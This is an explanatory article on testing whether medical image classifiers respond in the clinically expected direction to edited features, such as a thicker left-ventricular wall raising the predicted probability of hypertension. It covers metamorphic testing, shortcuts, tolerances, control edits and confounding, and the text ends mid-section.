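# Testing whether medical image models respond to clinical features in the expected direction

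## What a directional test is and why accuracy is not enough

Doctors looking for signs of high blood pressure (hypertension) in a heart scan expect to find a thickened LV myocardium. This is the muscular wall of the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body. If a model estimates the patient's likelihood of hypertension from the same scan, its estimate should go up when that wall is thicker and down when it is thinner. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of medical knowledge that experts may want to check a model against.

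A directional test checks whether a model's output rises or falls as expected when a named clinical feature changes in a stated way. It can apply to any medical image model, as long as someone can name the feature and the expected direction. The usual measures of a model's quality, such as accuracy, show how often the output is right but not what in the image it depends on.

### Why high blood pressure thickens the wall

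Work on heart scans often focuses on three structures. The left ventricular (LV) cavity is the blood-filled space inside the left ventricle, and the LV myocardium is the muscle around it. The third is the cavity of the right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs. In a slice across the heart, the LV cavity looks roughly round, the myocardium forms a ring around it, and the right ventricle lies against one side of the ring. Because the LV cavity and the myocardium share a boundary, the cavity shrinks when the myocardium thickens inwards.

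With every beat, the left ventricle pushes blood out against the pressure in the arteries. The review *Cardiac mechanotransduction from development to disease* explains that higher pressure inside the chamber directly raises the stress in its wall. This relation is a form of Laplace's law, given in *The role of ventricular remodeling in the early decompensation of cardiorenal syndrome*, in which wall stress is proportional to the pressure and the radius of the chamber, and inversely proportional to twice the wall's thickness. If the pressure rises by a quarter and the radius stays the same, the thickness must also grow by a quarter to restore the original stress.

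In rough outline, heart muscle cells under high pressure add new contractile units side by side, which thickens each cell and therefore the wall, as Mutai, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hypertension and left ventricular geometry*. Early on, the wall may thicken relative to a smaller cavity while total muscle mass stays normal. If the load persists, the mass becomes abnormally large, which doctors call left ventricular hypertrophy.

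There is good evidence that blood pressure affects heart wall thickness and is not merely correlated with it. Lu, McGurk and colleagues (2025), in *New Genetic Loci Implicated in Cardiac Morphology and Function*, measured wall thickness in heart scans of up to 47,549 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They then used inherited differences in blood pressure as a natural experiment, and found that blood pressure affects wall thickness and that the effect varies by region of the wall.

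Wall thickness alone is not enough to diagnose hypertension, though. Mutai and colleagues cite a study of people aged 60 to 85 with long-standing hypertension in which only 44% had left ventricular hypertrophy. They also list other diseases that thicken the wall, such as amyloidosis, a buildup of abnormal protein in the tissue. The cardiologist's expectation is therefore only about direction: other things equal, a thicker wall makes hypertension more likely.

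### What a classifier puts out, and how people score it

A medical image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each disease, which its users read as a probability. The hypertension model of Guo and colleagues takes in a heart MRI as a video of 50 frames, each 128 by 128 pixels, or about 819,000 numbers per patient. Nobody has to program into such a network that the heart has a wall, or that the wall's thickness matters. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels of past patients, and the network can end up using anything in the images that improves that fit.

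Users need a threshold to turn a probability into a yes or no. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, experts often recommend 10%, because missing a cancer is much worse than operating too extensively on a benign tumour.

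Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's yes-or-no answer is correct. It is easy to understand but can be inflated. If 10 people in 100 have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this problem, noting that accuracy can be high even when the classifier does very poorly on the rarer class.

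AUROC avoids that problem. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues use data on 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 malignant and 460 benign. That makes 199,640 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign case, and the model's AUROC of 0.91 means that it scored the malignant case higher in about 91% of them. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely, as in the hypertension model of Guo and colleagues, which had an accuracy of 0.87 but an AUROC of only 0.65.

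AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the tumour model's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though doctors would then advise even the highest-risk woman against advanced surgery. A more important limit here is that AUROC compares pairs of different people, who differ in age, build, scanner and many other ways besides the feature of interest. It never compares a patient's scan with the same scan with a thicker wall, so a model can rank patients well while responding to wall thickness in the wrong direction, or not at all.

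*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) reports a similar problem in a pilot study that used tables of patient measurements rather than images. Three models of heart disease had AUROCs between 0.849 and 0.900. The researchers then raised one value in each record, the ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart muscle. This should not lower the predicted risk, but it did for 77 to 87% of the 61 test patients, depending on the model. The sample is small, and because three quite different kinds of model erred in the same direction, the data are also suspect. An outcome column coded the wrong way round would produce the same pattern. That would also be a serious fault, and AUROC would not reveal it, because the test labels would be reversed along with the training labels.

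### Shortcuts

A high score can mislead, usually because the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Researchers have documented many shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical markings on the skin in dermatological photographs, chest drains and side markers in X-rays, and the maker of the MRI scanner. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so a model that detects drains will find many patients with collapsed lungs, but those patients have already been diagnosed. *SHORTKIT-ML* reports a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy.

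DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many groups had published that year, using the same kind of data. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American institution. Any systematic difference between the two sources, even the typeface of a marker, therefore also separated the COVID-19 images from the rest. The models did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region.

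DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model at a new hospital is not enough, because some shortcuts also work there. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, about as well in Spain as in America. If either correlates with the diagnosis in both places, the model keeps part of its score by relying on it. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

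Models that answer written questions about images can use the wording of the question as a shortcut. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-capable model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. They also ran four leading models on six benchmarks without the images, and on average the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. A hypertension classifier receives no text, so it can't use this shortcut, but the results show that a model can get a top score on a medical image benchmark without using the image.

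A model that predicts hypertension from heart MRI could be relying on body fat, which is associated with hypertension, because a chest MRI also shows the fat under the skin. A cardiologist who reviewed the work of Guo and colleagues raised the concern that if the output came from abdominal fat, it would probably not matter which part of the heart one replaced. Such a model could still score above chance on real patients.

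### The three possible results

Suppose a model predicts a 0.40 probability of hypertension from a scan. Someone edits the scan to thicken only the LV myocardium and runs the model again. The predicted probability can rise, fall, or stay the same.

If an edit thickens the wall, the expected change is a rise in the model's output, say from 0.40 to 0.52. If the output stays at 0.40, the model may not be using wall thickness at all, or the edit may have been too slight to register. A fall, say to 0.31, is the opposite change and the most worrying result, though the edit itself may be at fault if it disturbed something besides the wall. If an edit thins the wall, a fall is the expected change and a rise is the opposite change.

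Comparing the probabilities is better than comparing the yes-or-no labels. With a threshold of 0.5, the rise to 0.52 changes the label from "no" to "yes". A rise to 0.47 would also be in the expected direction, but the label would stay "no".

An invariance test is the counterpart. It checks that the output stays the same when something clinically irrelevant changes, such as a text label that the scanner prints in the corner of the image. The same three outputs then mean different things:

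| Output after the edit (0.40 before) | Edit thickened the LV myocardium | Edit changed the scanner's text label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | expected change | fails: the output depends on the label |
| 0.40 | no change | passes |
| 0.31 | opposite change | fails: the output depends on the label |

The two tests work best together. Editing an image leaves faint traces in the pixels, and a model whose output rose slightly in response to these traces would pass the thickening test for the wrong reason. Changing the text label would reveal this, because the output would rise then too.

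### Where the idea comes from

Both kinds of test descend from a software engineering technique called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from the problem that testing a program normally requires a test oracle, some way of knowing the correct output, and many programs have none. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can easily confirm that a path is the shortest. But if the connections run both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so a tester can swap the start and destination and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct distance.

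A rule like this, about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, is called a metamorphic relation. A violation proves that there is a fault somewhere, but satisfying the relation proves little, because the program could have both distances wrong by the same amount.

In *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) applied the technique to classifiers of everyday photographs. A classifier's output should stay similar when the background changes but the object remains, and should change when the object is removed. By their measure, more than 5.3% of the classifiers' correct predictions relied on features outside the object, even though all of these predictions counted as successes when accuracy was calculated.

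The name "directional" comes from work on language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method whose invariance tests and "directional expectation tests" both borrow from metamorphic testing. The paper applied them to software that rates how positive or negative a text is. One invariance test changes the place name in a tweet about an airline and checks that the rating stays the same. One directional test adds "You are lame." and checks that the rating does not become more positive, with a failure counted when it moves the wrong way by more than 0.1. When negative phrases were added, Google's commercial service failed in 34.6% of cases. Among the research models, RoBERTa failed 13.2% of these tests and BERT failed none, even though RoBERTa was slightly more accurate on a standard benchmark (94.8% against 92.7%).

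CheckList's rule is lenient because a rating that does not change at all passes. That may be too lenient for a hypertension model, because a model whose output never responds to wall thickness would pass even though the cardiologist expects a response. Whoever writes the test has to decide how to count unchanged outputs.

Directional tests suit medical images because an altered scan has no correct answer. Once someone has thickened the wall in a patient's MRI, the image no longer shows a real person whose hypertension status could be looked up. The model's outputs for the original and altered scans can still be compared. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) describes CheckList as testing whether two outputs stand in the right relation, regardless of whether either is correct. Wu and colleagues note that even with unaltered records, nobody can verify an individual risk estimate for most patients.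 Directional tests also need no labels, so a hospital could run them on scans for which it has no confirmed diagnosis.

### How this differs from a heat map

To find out what a medical image model relies on, researchers most often use a heat map, or saliency map. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* defines this as a picture in which the brightness or colour of each pixel indicates how much that area affects the prediction. Clinicians then judge whether the bright areas are in sensible places. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier from 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correctly classified images and found that 95% fully or partly matched the region where they expected the abnormality.

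That is some reassurance, but only about location. A heat map that highlights the LV myocardium is compatible with a model that raises its estimate for a thick wall, one that lowers it, or one that responds to the brightness or texture of the muscle and not its thickness. Some methods show whether each pixel pushed the prediction up or down, but thickening a wall moves a whole boundary and changes many pixels together, and no single pixel represents thickness. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that saliency maps rarely separate what drives a prediction from what merely accompanies it, and that they are especially persuasive when they match a clinician's intuition.

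Heat maps can still help identify features that a model may be relying on. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, they often highlighted the laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of an X-ray is left or right. The style of these letters differed between the COVID-19 images and the others. The maps could not show how the markers affected the prediction, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker in the style more common among COVID-19 patients raised the predicted odds of the disease, and one in the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the output significantly less.

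## Turning a clinical association into a test

The statement "Long-standing hypertension thickens the wall of the left ventricle" is too vague to test a model with. The test writer must choose a feature and its unit, a direction, the size and range of the change, the patients it applies to, and what stays constant. They also need a tolerance, a control edit and a criterion for passing.

"Wall thickness" can mean the maximum or an average, and the wall thickens with every contraction, so the test must specify both the measure and the point in the heartbeat. Lu and colleagues averaged the thickness within each of 16 regions at end-diastole, when the ventricle is full and its muscle relaxed. Other researchers use the maximum. The test can use either measure, in millimetres, as long as it uses the same one for the edit and the measurement.

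The change should be of a size that occurs in patients. *Cardiac magnetic resonance characteristics and prognostic associations of hypertension-mediated left ventricular hypertrophy* (Naderi, van Duijvenboden and colleagues, 2026) reports a median maximal wall thickness of 10 mm for people with raised blood pressure. The median was 13 mm in concentric hypertrophy, where the muscle mass is abnormally large but the cavity is not. Thickening a wall from 10 to 13 mm is therefore a large but realistic change.

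The test also has an upper limit on wall thickness. *Prevalence of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy in the UK Biobank Population* (Lopes, Aung and colleagues, 2021) defines hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle itself, by a wall at least 15 mm thick that the load on the heart does not explain. Above 15 mm, a thicker wall increasingly suggests a diagnosis other than hypertension, so a cardiologist might no longer expect the model's estimate for hypertension to rise.

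### The rule, the tolerance and the violation rate

Let x be the original scan, φ(x) the edited scan and f the model's output. If the edit should raise the output, the rule is:

f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

Here ε is the tolerance, the small change in the wrong direction that the test allows. If the edit should lower the output, the rule becomes f(φ(x)) ≤ f(x) + ε. An invariance test requires |f(φ(x)) − f(x)| < ε. Wu and colleagues set ε at 0.01 for the two directional forms and 0.05 for invariance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a prediction that falls from 0.40 to 0.395 after thickening passes, but one that falls to 0.38 is a violation.

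The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of cases tested, so 12 violations in 60 patients is a rate of 20%. A report should give the number of cases tested alongside the rate, because filters can remove cases before the test. In Wu and colleagues' pilot study, one deliberately corrupted model had a recorded rate of zero only because the filter had excluded every patient.

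A fixed tolerance is not equally strict at all levels of predicted risk. For example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a fall from 0.020 to 0.012, which cuts the predicted risk by 40%, but counts a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 as a violation, even though it hardly matters. One remedy is to apply the tolerance to the log-odds instead. Testers should choose the tolerance before they see the results, for instance by measuring how much the output varies under edits that should have no effect.

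Like CheckList's rule, this one counts an unchanged output as a pass. A tester who expects a real response can require a minimum rise, δ, by replacing the right-hand side with f(x) + δ. Separate counts of expected, absent and opposite changes are often more informative.

Much testing of image classifiers tests only for invariance. *TestifAI* (2026), for example, treats metamorphic relations as changes that should preserve the label, such as rotation, and measures the share of images the classifier still labels correctly. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) criticises medical stress tests for relying on simple changes, such as brightness and flips, and proposes realistic changes of scanner or patient group instead. A directional test must instead change the sign of disease itself.

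### Checking the expectation before the model

A violation indicates a fault in the model only if the expectation was right. Wu and colleagues therefore propose five validation layers in CLINMT, their framework for testing clinical models. When they published it in July 2026, they had applied three of these layers to their 12 rules for intensive care.

| Layer | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
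| 1. Clinical grounding | Cite an authoritative guideline and explain the rule in plain language | applied |
| 2. Clinician review | Two or three intensive care physicians judge each rule; below 80% agreement, it is revised or dropped | planned |
| 3. Empirical direction check | Confirm the direction statistically in the records of patients set aside for this purpose | planned |
| 4. Limits on the change | Choose its size by clinical convention and exclude physiologically impossible values | applied |
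| 5. Formal type | Label the rule as increasing, decreasing or invariance | applied |

The two missing layers are the most likely to expose a wrong expectation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one of their pilot rules may not hold in every group of patients. Under that rule, higher resting blood pressure should not lower the predicted risk of heart disease. Another rule requires the predicted risk of death to stay the same when the type of intensive care unit changes. Its only cited source is "consensus", and a physician might well object that the type of unit is a clue to how ill a patient is.

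For wall thickness and hypertension, the first layer is easy because the mechanism is well established. The third layer takes more work, but large heart scan studies already provide much of what is required.

### How closely wall thickness follows blood pressure

*Characterizing the hypertensive cardiovascular phenotype in the UK Biobank* (Elghazaly, McCracken and colleagues, 2023) compared 15,107 people with diagnosed hypertension and 23,988 without. After adjustment for age, sex, body mass index and other risk factors, maximal wall thickness was 0.24 standard deviations greater in the hypertensive group. The difference grew with years since diagnosis. It was 0.335 standard deviations in treated patients whose blood pressure was still high, but only 0.055 in those whose treatment was working.

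The difference is in the expected direction but small. If two groups follow bell curves of equal width with means 0.24 standard deviations apart, a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower one only about 57% of the time. The label "hypertension" also covers many people whose medication has kept their wall thickness nearly normal. A model trained on such labels may therefore respond only weakly to wall thickness even if nothing is wrong with it.

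Left ventricular hypertrophy is rarer still. Naderi and colleagues studied 24,463 UK Biobank participants with hypertension, counting anyone with a blood pressure of at least 130/85. Only 368 of them (1.5%) had hypertrophy, defined as a left ventricular muscle mass above 70 grams per square metre of body surface in men and 55 in women. The researchers had excluded 1,099 people whose measurements fitted none of their categories, but even if all of these had hypertrophy, the share would be under 6%. Mutai and colleagues cite a much higher figure, 44%, for older people with long-standing hypertension. The UK Biobank volunteers are a fairly healthy group, and many had only slightly raised pressure.

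In 253 of the 368, the cavity had grown along with the muscle. The median wall thickness in these 253 was 11 mm, barely above the 10 mm in people with normal hearts. A test of wall thickness therefore largely misses this form of hypertrophy, and a test of muscle mass would work better.

Besides hypertension and amyloidosis, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and years of intense athletic training can also thicken the wall. Li, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Developing an Echocardiography-Based, Automatic Deep Learning Framework*, trained a model to separate amyloidosis and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from hypertension and other causes in ultrasound scans. They note that these conditions can look alike and that doctors often need advanced imaging or a tissue sample to be sure. In a clinic where every patient already has a thick wall, an even thicker one could lower the estimate for hypertension,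 because hypertrophic cardiomyopathy becomes more likely. The same edit can therefore be expected to raise the estimate in a general population but lower it in a specialist clinic, so the test must specify which patients it applies to.

### When texture changes before shape

Early hypertension may leave signs in heart images other than a thick wall. *A Radiomics Approach to Analyze Cardiac Alterations in Hypertension* (Cetin, Petersen and colleagues, 2020) compared 100 people with hypertension and 100 without, none of whom had known cardiovascular disease. Radiomics means computing many numerical measures of shape, brightness and texture from an outlined part of an image. From 686 such measures, an algorithm selected the combination of 11 that best separated the two groups. All 11 measured brightness or texture rather than size or shape. Together they reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with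 0.62 for conventional measurements such as chamber volumes.

With 686 candidate measures and only 200 hearts, some of the selected measures could easily be flukes. *Radiomics Signatures of Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Cardiac MRI* (Cetin, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2020), a larger study by the same group, compared 1,394 people with hypertension and 1,394 healthy people. This time the best single measure described shape. The heart muscle had less surface area for its volume in the hypertensive group, which fits a thicker wall. The difference may also partly reflect sex, since 56% of the hypertensive group were men but only 42% of the healthy group, and men have larger hearts. Three of the five measures in the final model still described texture. The model scored 0.72 against 0.69 for conventional measurements, a smaller advantage than in the earlier study.

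Texture may therefore be a legitimate sign of hypertension, though the evidence is weaker than the first study suggested. In the test, a model that relies on texture may barely respond to a thicker wall, even if it is using a real sign of disease. An edit that blurs the muscle while thickening it could also change the model's output solely because the texture changed.

### How far the prediction should move

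Simple probabilities show roughly what response to expect. Suppose that 30% of patients have hypertension, and that a thick wall occurs in 20% of them and in 5% of everyone else. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from UK Biobank. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of hypertension for each kind of wall:

- **Thick wall:** (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.060 / 0.095, or about 63%.
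- **Normal wall:** (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.240 / 0.905, or about 27%.

Finding a thick wall raises the probability of hypertension from 30% to 63%, while finding a normal wall lowers it only to about 27%. A normal wall is weak evidence against hypertension because most people with hypertension also have one.

The same asymmetry should appear when someone edits scans. Thickening a normal wall should raise the prediction from about 27% towards 63%. Thinning a normal wall a little should hardly change the prediction, because the wall is still normal. Only thinning a thick wall should cause a large fall, and in this example fewer than one patient in ten has a thick wall. Across an ordinary group of patients, thickening should therefore change predictions far more than thinning, and a test that required equal and opposite changes would fail a good model.

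The size of the jump depends on how much more common thick walls are in hypertension, here four times, and not on how common they are overall. If 1.5% of people with hypertension and 0.375% of others had a thick wall, finding one would still raise the probability of hypertension to about 63%. But the training data would contain very few thick walls, and using them would hardly improve the model's AUROC, so training could easily produce a model that ignores them.

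### Why it does not matter that hypertension comes first

High blood pressure thickens the heart wall, but there is no good evidence that a thick wall raises blood pressure. Lu and colleagues found no significant effect of wall thickness on blood pressure when they ran their genetic analysis in reverse. *Genome-wide association analysis of left ventricular imaging-derived phenotypes identifies 72 risk loci* also reports no significant effect of regional wall thickness on hypertension. If a surgeon could thicken a patient's heart wall, their blood pressure would probably stay the same, so it might seem wrong to expect the model's output to rise.

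The model estimates a cause from its effect, much as a nurse infers a fever from a thermometer. Dipping the thermometer in hot tea does not make the patient ill, but a nurse who sees only the reading should still suspect a fever. The model likewise has only the image. It should output the probability of hypertension among people whose scans look like this one, and a thicker wall is evidence for hypertension whether disease or an editing program produced it.

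*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) calls this anticausal prediction and likens patterns in a brain scan to symptoms such as the tremor in Parkinson's disease. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) contrasts it with predicting labels that people assign by looking at the image, which could change if the image were edited. Doctors diagnose hypertension with an arm cuff rather than from the image, so editing the image would not change that label.

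Because hypertension causes the wall to thicken, a passed test cannot show that making the wall thinner would treat the patient's hypertension. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) warns against this kind of inference, since a change that moves a model's output need not affect the real outcome. Real hypertension also changes more than the wall. Elghazaly and colleagues found larger left atria and stiffer aortas too, which an edit to the wall alone leaves unchanged. The model may therefore reasonably respond less than the Bayes example suggests.

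### When other features stay the same

"People with hypertension have thicker walls" describes a difference between people, but an edit should change only one feature of a single scan. An association across all patients (a marginal association) can vanish or even reverse when the other features are held fixed (a conditional association).

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with invented numbers. A patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes, and 15% of patients have it. With their numbers, a patient with a reading of 140 has about a 93% chance of diabetes after an average breakfast of 60 units of carbohydrate, but only about a 2% chance after a breakfast of 100, because the breakfast then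 explains most of the high reading. The best possible model therefore lowers its estimate when carbohydrates go up and the reading stays the same, and a tester who expected no response or a rise would wrongly fail it.

Statisticians call a feature like breakfast a suppressor. It gives no information about the disease on its own but helps the model interpret another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with even simpler arithmetic. If one measurement is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, the best estimate of the signal is the first minus the second, so the noise gets a negative weight. Haufe and colleagues point out that suppressors often do not match what experts expect to matter, which makes it risky to judge a model by those expectations alone.

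Body size could play this role in heart scans. Lu and colleagues found that larger people have thicker heart walls, so a 12 mm wall is more unusual in a small person than in a large one. If an edit makes the body in the image bigger but leaves the wall at 12 mm, a good model might lower its estimate of hypertension. Yet across all patients, heavier people have hypertension more often. A test based on that association would require a higher output for the bigger body, which could be wrong for this edit.

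Wall thickness is also hard to change on its own. An edit can thicken the wall inwards, which shrinks the cavity, or outwards, which enlarges the whole heart. In the UK Biobank data of Elghazaly and colleagues, people with hypertension had slightly larger cavities, by 0.10 standard deviations, and more muscle relative to the cavity. Inward thickening therefore makes the ratio of muscle to cavity more typical of hypertension, but makes the cavity size less typical. Testers could run both versions and report the results separately.

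The association may also disappear when another feature is held fixed. If the texture of the heart muscle already indicates years of high pressure, thickness might add no information among hearts with the same texture. Changing the thickness but not the texture should then have no effect on the model's output.

Clinicians reviewing a rule should consider two patients whose scans differ only in wall thickness, and judge which is more likely to have hypertension. The empirical check should make the same comparison as far as the data allow, using patients of similar body size and cavity volume. The adjustments of Elghazaly and colleagues do this only partly, because they include body mass index but not the other features of the scan. Martin and Haufe argue that identifying which features are suppressors requires causal knowledge as well as data.

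### The control edit and the finished test

A pixel in a UK Biobank heart scan is 1.8 mm wide, so 3 mm of extra wall is less than two pixels. Adding it requires stretching the image and calculating new brightness values, which can blur the edge of the muscle.

A control edit measures how much of the model's response comes from such side effects. It should be of the same size and kind but leave the clinical feature unchanged. One option is to thicken the wall by 3 mm and then shrink it back, so that the image goes through similar processing but the wall ends up at its original thickness. Another is to move the edge of a nearby organ, such as the liver, by the same distance. Both controls are imperfect, because the first processes the image twice and the second changes a different part of it. If thickening the wall raises the output by 0.06 and the control edit raises it by 0.05, only about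 0.01 of the increase can be attributed to the thicker wall.

A complete test of a hypertension model could look like this. The numbers are reasonable choices, not established standards.

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Feature and unit | Maximal thickness of the LV myocardium at end-diastole, in millimetres |
| Direction | A thicker wall raises the predicted probability of hypertension |
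| Size and range | Add 3 mm to walls of 9 to 11 mm, so that none reaches 15 mm |
| Patients | Adults without known hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, amyloidosis or intense athletic training |
| Held constant | LV cavity, right ventricle, body outline, and the brightness and texture of the muscle |
| Tolerance | 0.01 |
| Control edit | Thicken by 3 mm, then restore the original thickness |
| Pass criterion | Violations in at most 5% of patients, and a clearly larger average rise than after the control edit |

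The edit thickens the wall outwards because the cavity stays the same. This makes the whole heart slightly larger, which is another change the control edit does not capture.

### Many edited images from few patients

Editing scans takes little effort, so a tester can make 50 versions of each scan and turn 20 patients into 1,000 pairs of images. The 1,000 results are not independent, because a model that responds oddly to one patient's heart will probably do so in most versions of that scan. By a standard formula, the effective number of independent pairs is the total number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per patient and ρ is the correlation between changes in the model's output for the same patient. With 50 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 25.5, so the 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 39 independent ones.

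The simplest solution is to calculate one number per patient. For each version, the tester subtracts the original output from the edited output, then subtracts the change after the matching control edit. Averaging these differences within each patient gives 20 numbers, which the tester can analyze with a standard paired test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. To get a confidence interval, the tester can repeatedly draw 20 patients at random, with replacement, and recalculate the average each time, keeping each patient's images together. A mixed-effects model, which gives each patient a separate baseline and response, is useful when the edits vary in size. If the edits use anatomy from other people's scans, the analysis must also account for donors who appear more than once.

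Calculating the violation rate within each patient first, then averaging across patients, prevents one person with hundreds of edited scans from dominating the result. The rate should be reported with the average change in output, because the average can hide opposite responses. If the output rises by 0.10 in 70 patients and falls by 0.08 in the other 30, it rises by 0.046 on average, but the model violates the rule in 30% of patients.

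## Comparing predictions with measured features in real patients

The simplest way to check the cardiologist's expectation is to use unedited scans from patients whose scans weren't used to train the model. The tester measures the thickness of the LV myocardium in each scan and checks whether the model predicts a higher probability of hypertension for people with thicker walls. Every image is real, so editing traces can't affect the output. The drawback is that people with thick walls also differ from people with thin walls in many other ways.

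### How strong the trend should be

Even a very good model should show only a weak trend between predicted hypertension and wall thickness. In the UK Biobank data of Elghazaly and colleagues, 39% of people had diagnosed hypertension, and their walls were 0.24 standard deviations thicker than those of people without a diagnosis. The correlation between diagnosis and wall thickness was therefore about 0.12, calculated as 0.24 × √(0.39 × 0.61). A model that reproduced every diagnosis perfectly would have the same correlation with thickness. A tester needs roughly 550 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a flat trend in 50 scans is little evidence against a model.

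A much stronger correlation is not better. A model that used only wall thickness could have a correlation close to 1, but it would be poor at detecting hypertension because most people with hypertension have normal walls.

Random measurement error also flattens the trend. If it accounts for a fifth of the variation in measured thickness, the slope of the model's output against measured thickness shrinks by about a fifth.

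### Comparing similar patients

Men have larger hearts than women. *RoentMod*, a paper on synthetic chest X-rays, notes that models can accurately estimate age, sex and body size from images, and that this biases their predictions when a disease is more common in some groups. In the invented example below, a model that ignores the wall still shows the expected trend because it gives every man an output of 0.40 and every woman 0.20.

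| Patients | Wall under 10 mm | Wall of 10 mm or more |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 patients, output 0.40 | 150 patients, output 0.40 |
| Women | 150 patients, output 0.20 | 50 patients, output 0.20 |
| Everyone | 200 patients, average 0.25 | 200 patients, average 0.35 |

The average output rises from 0.25 to 0.35 because three quarters of the people with thick walls are men. It does not rise among men alone or among women alone.

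The same effect can hide a correct response. Suppose another model raises its output by 0.05 for a thick wall but starts from 0.20 for men and 0.40 for women. On the same patients, its average output falls from 0.35 for thin walls to 0.30 for thick ones, even though the output rises with thickness in both sexes.

The remedy is stratification, which means comparing patients only within groups of similar age, sex and body size. This brings the comparison closer to the conditional association that an edit tests. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) illustrates how the mix of patients can affect results. It found that chest X-ray models had different true and false positive rates across racial groups and between men and women. Part of these disparities disappeared when the researchers resampled the test patients to correct for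 differences in population and disease frequency.

Stratification quickly reduces the number of patients in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and four body-size bands make 32 groups, so 640 patients leave an average of 20 in each. Wider bands put more patients in each group but bring back some confounding, since a 50-year-old and a 59-year-old in the same band still differ in age. Testers can instead pair each patient with a similar one whose wall is thinner, or use a regression that adjusts for age and body size as continuous values.

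Muscle mass is a poor variable to hold constant because it depends largely on wall thickness. Among hearts of equal mass, those with thicker walls tend to have smaller cavities, so the comparison would also reflect differences in cavity size.

### Repeat scans of one patient

Comparing two scans of the same person controls for traits that stay fixed, including sex, height and inherited anatomy. The tester checks whether the model's output rises when the wall has thickened between scans and falls when it has thinned. Scans taken before and after treatment for high blood pressure suit this test because the treatment can thin the wall.

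The heart wall is rarely the only thing that changes during treatment. A patient whose wall shrinks from 13 to 12 mm over two years may also have lost weight, and the hospital may have replaced its scanner. If the model's output falls from 0.55 to 0.47, any of these changes could be responsible. Patients whose blood pressure did not change are a useful comparison group, since they also age and are affected by the same scanner change.

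Measurement error is a bigger problem here than in comparisons between people. If each measurement has a random error of 0.5 mm, the difference between two measurements has an error of about 0.7 mm, which is most of the 1 mm change in this example. Testers also shouldn't select patients for having an unusually high first measurement. Some of those measurements will be high by chance, and the second will then be lower even if the heart has not changed.

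Pairs of scans taken an hour apart give the tester a realistic basis for choosing the tolerance. The wall has no time to change between scans, so any difference in the model's output comes from the patient's position, their breathing or noise in the image.

### Information that a network carries but may not use

Some researchers measure how much anatomical information a model's internal features contain, rather than looking at its output. Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, did this for models that detect severe left ventricular hypertrophy in chest X-rays. The task is hard because an X-ray shows the heart's outline but doesn't distinguish the wall from the cavity. The researchers used CheXchoNet, a dataset that pairs chest X-rays with heart measurements from ultrasound, and selected equal numbers of images with and without severe hypertrophy.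 This left 11,190 X-rays from 6,021 patients for training and 534 from 310 patients for the final test.

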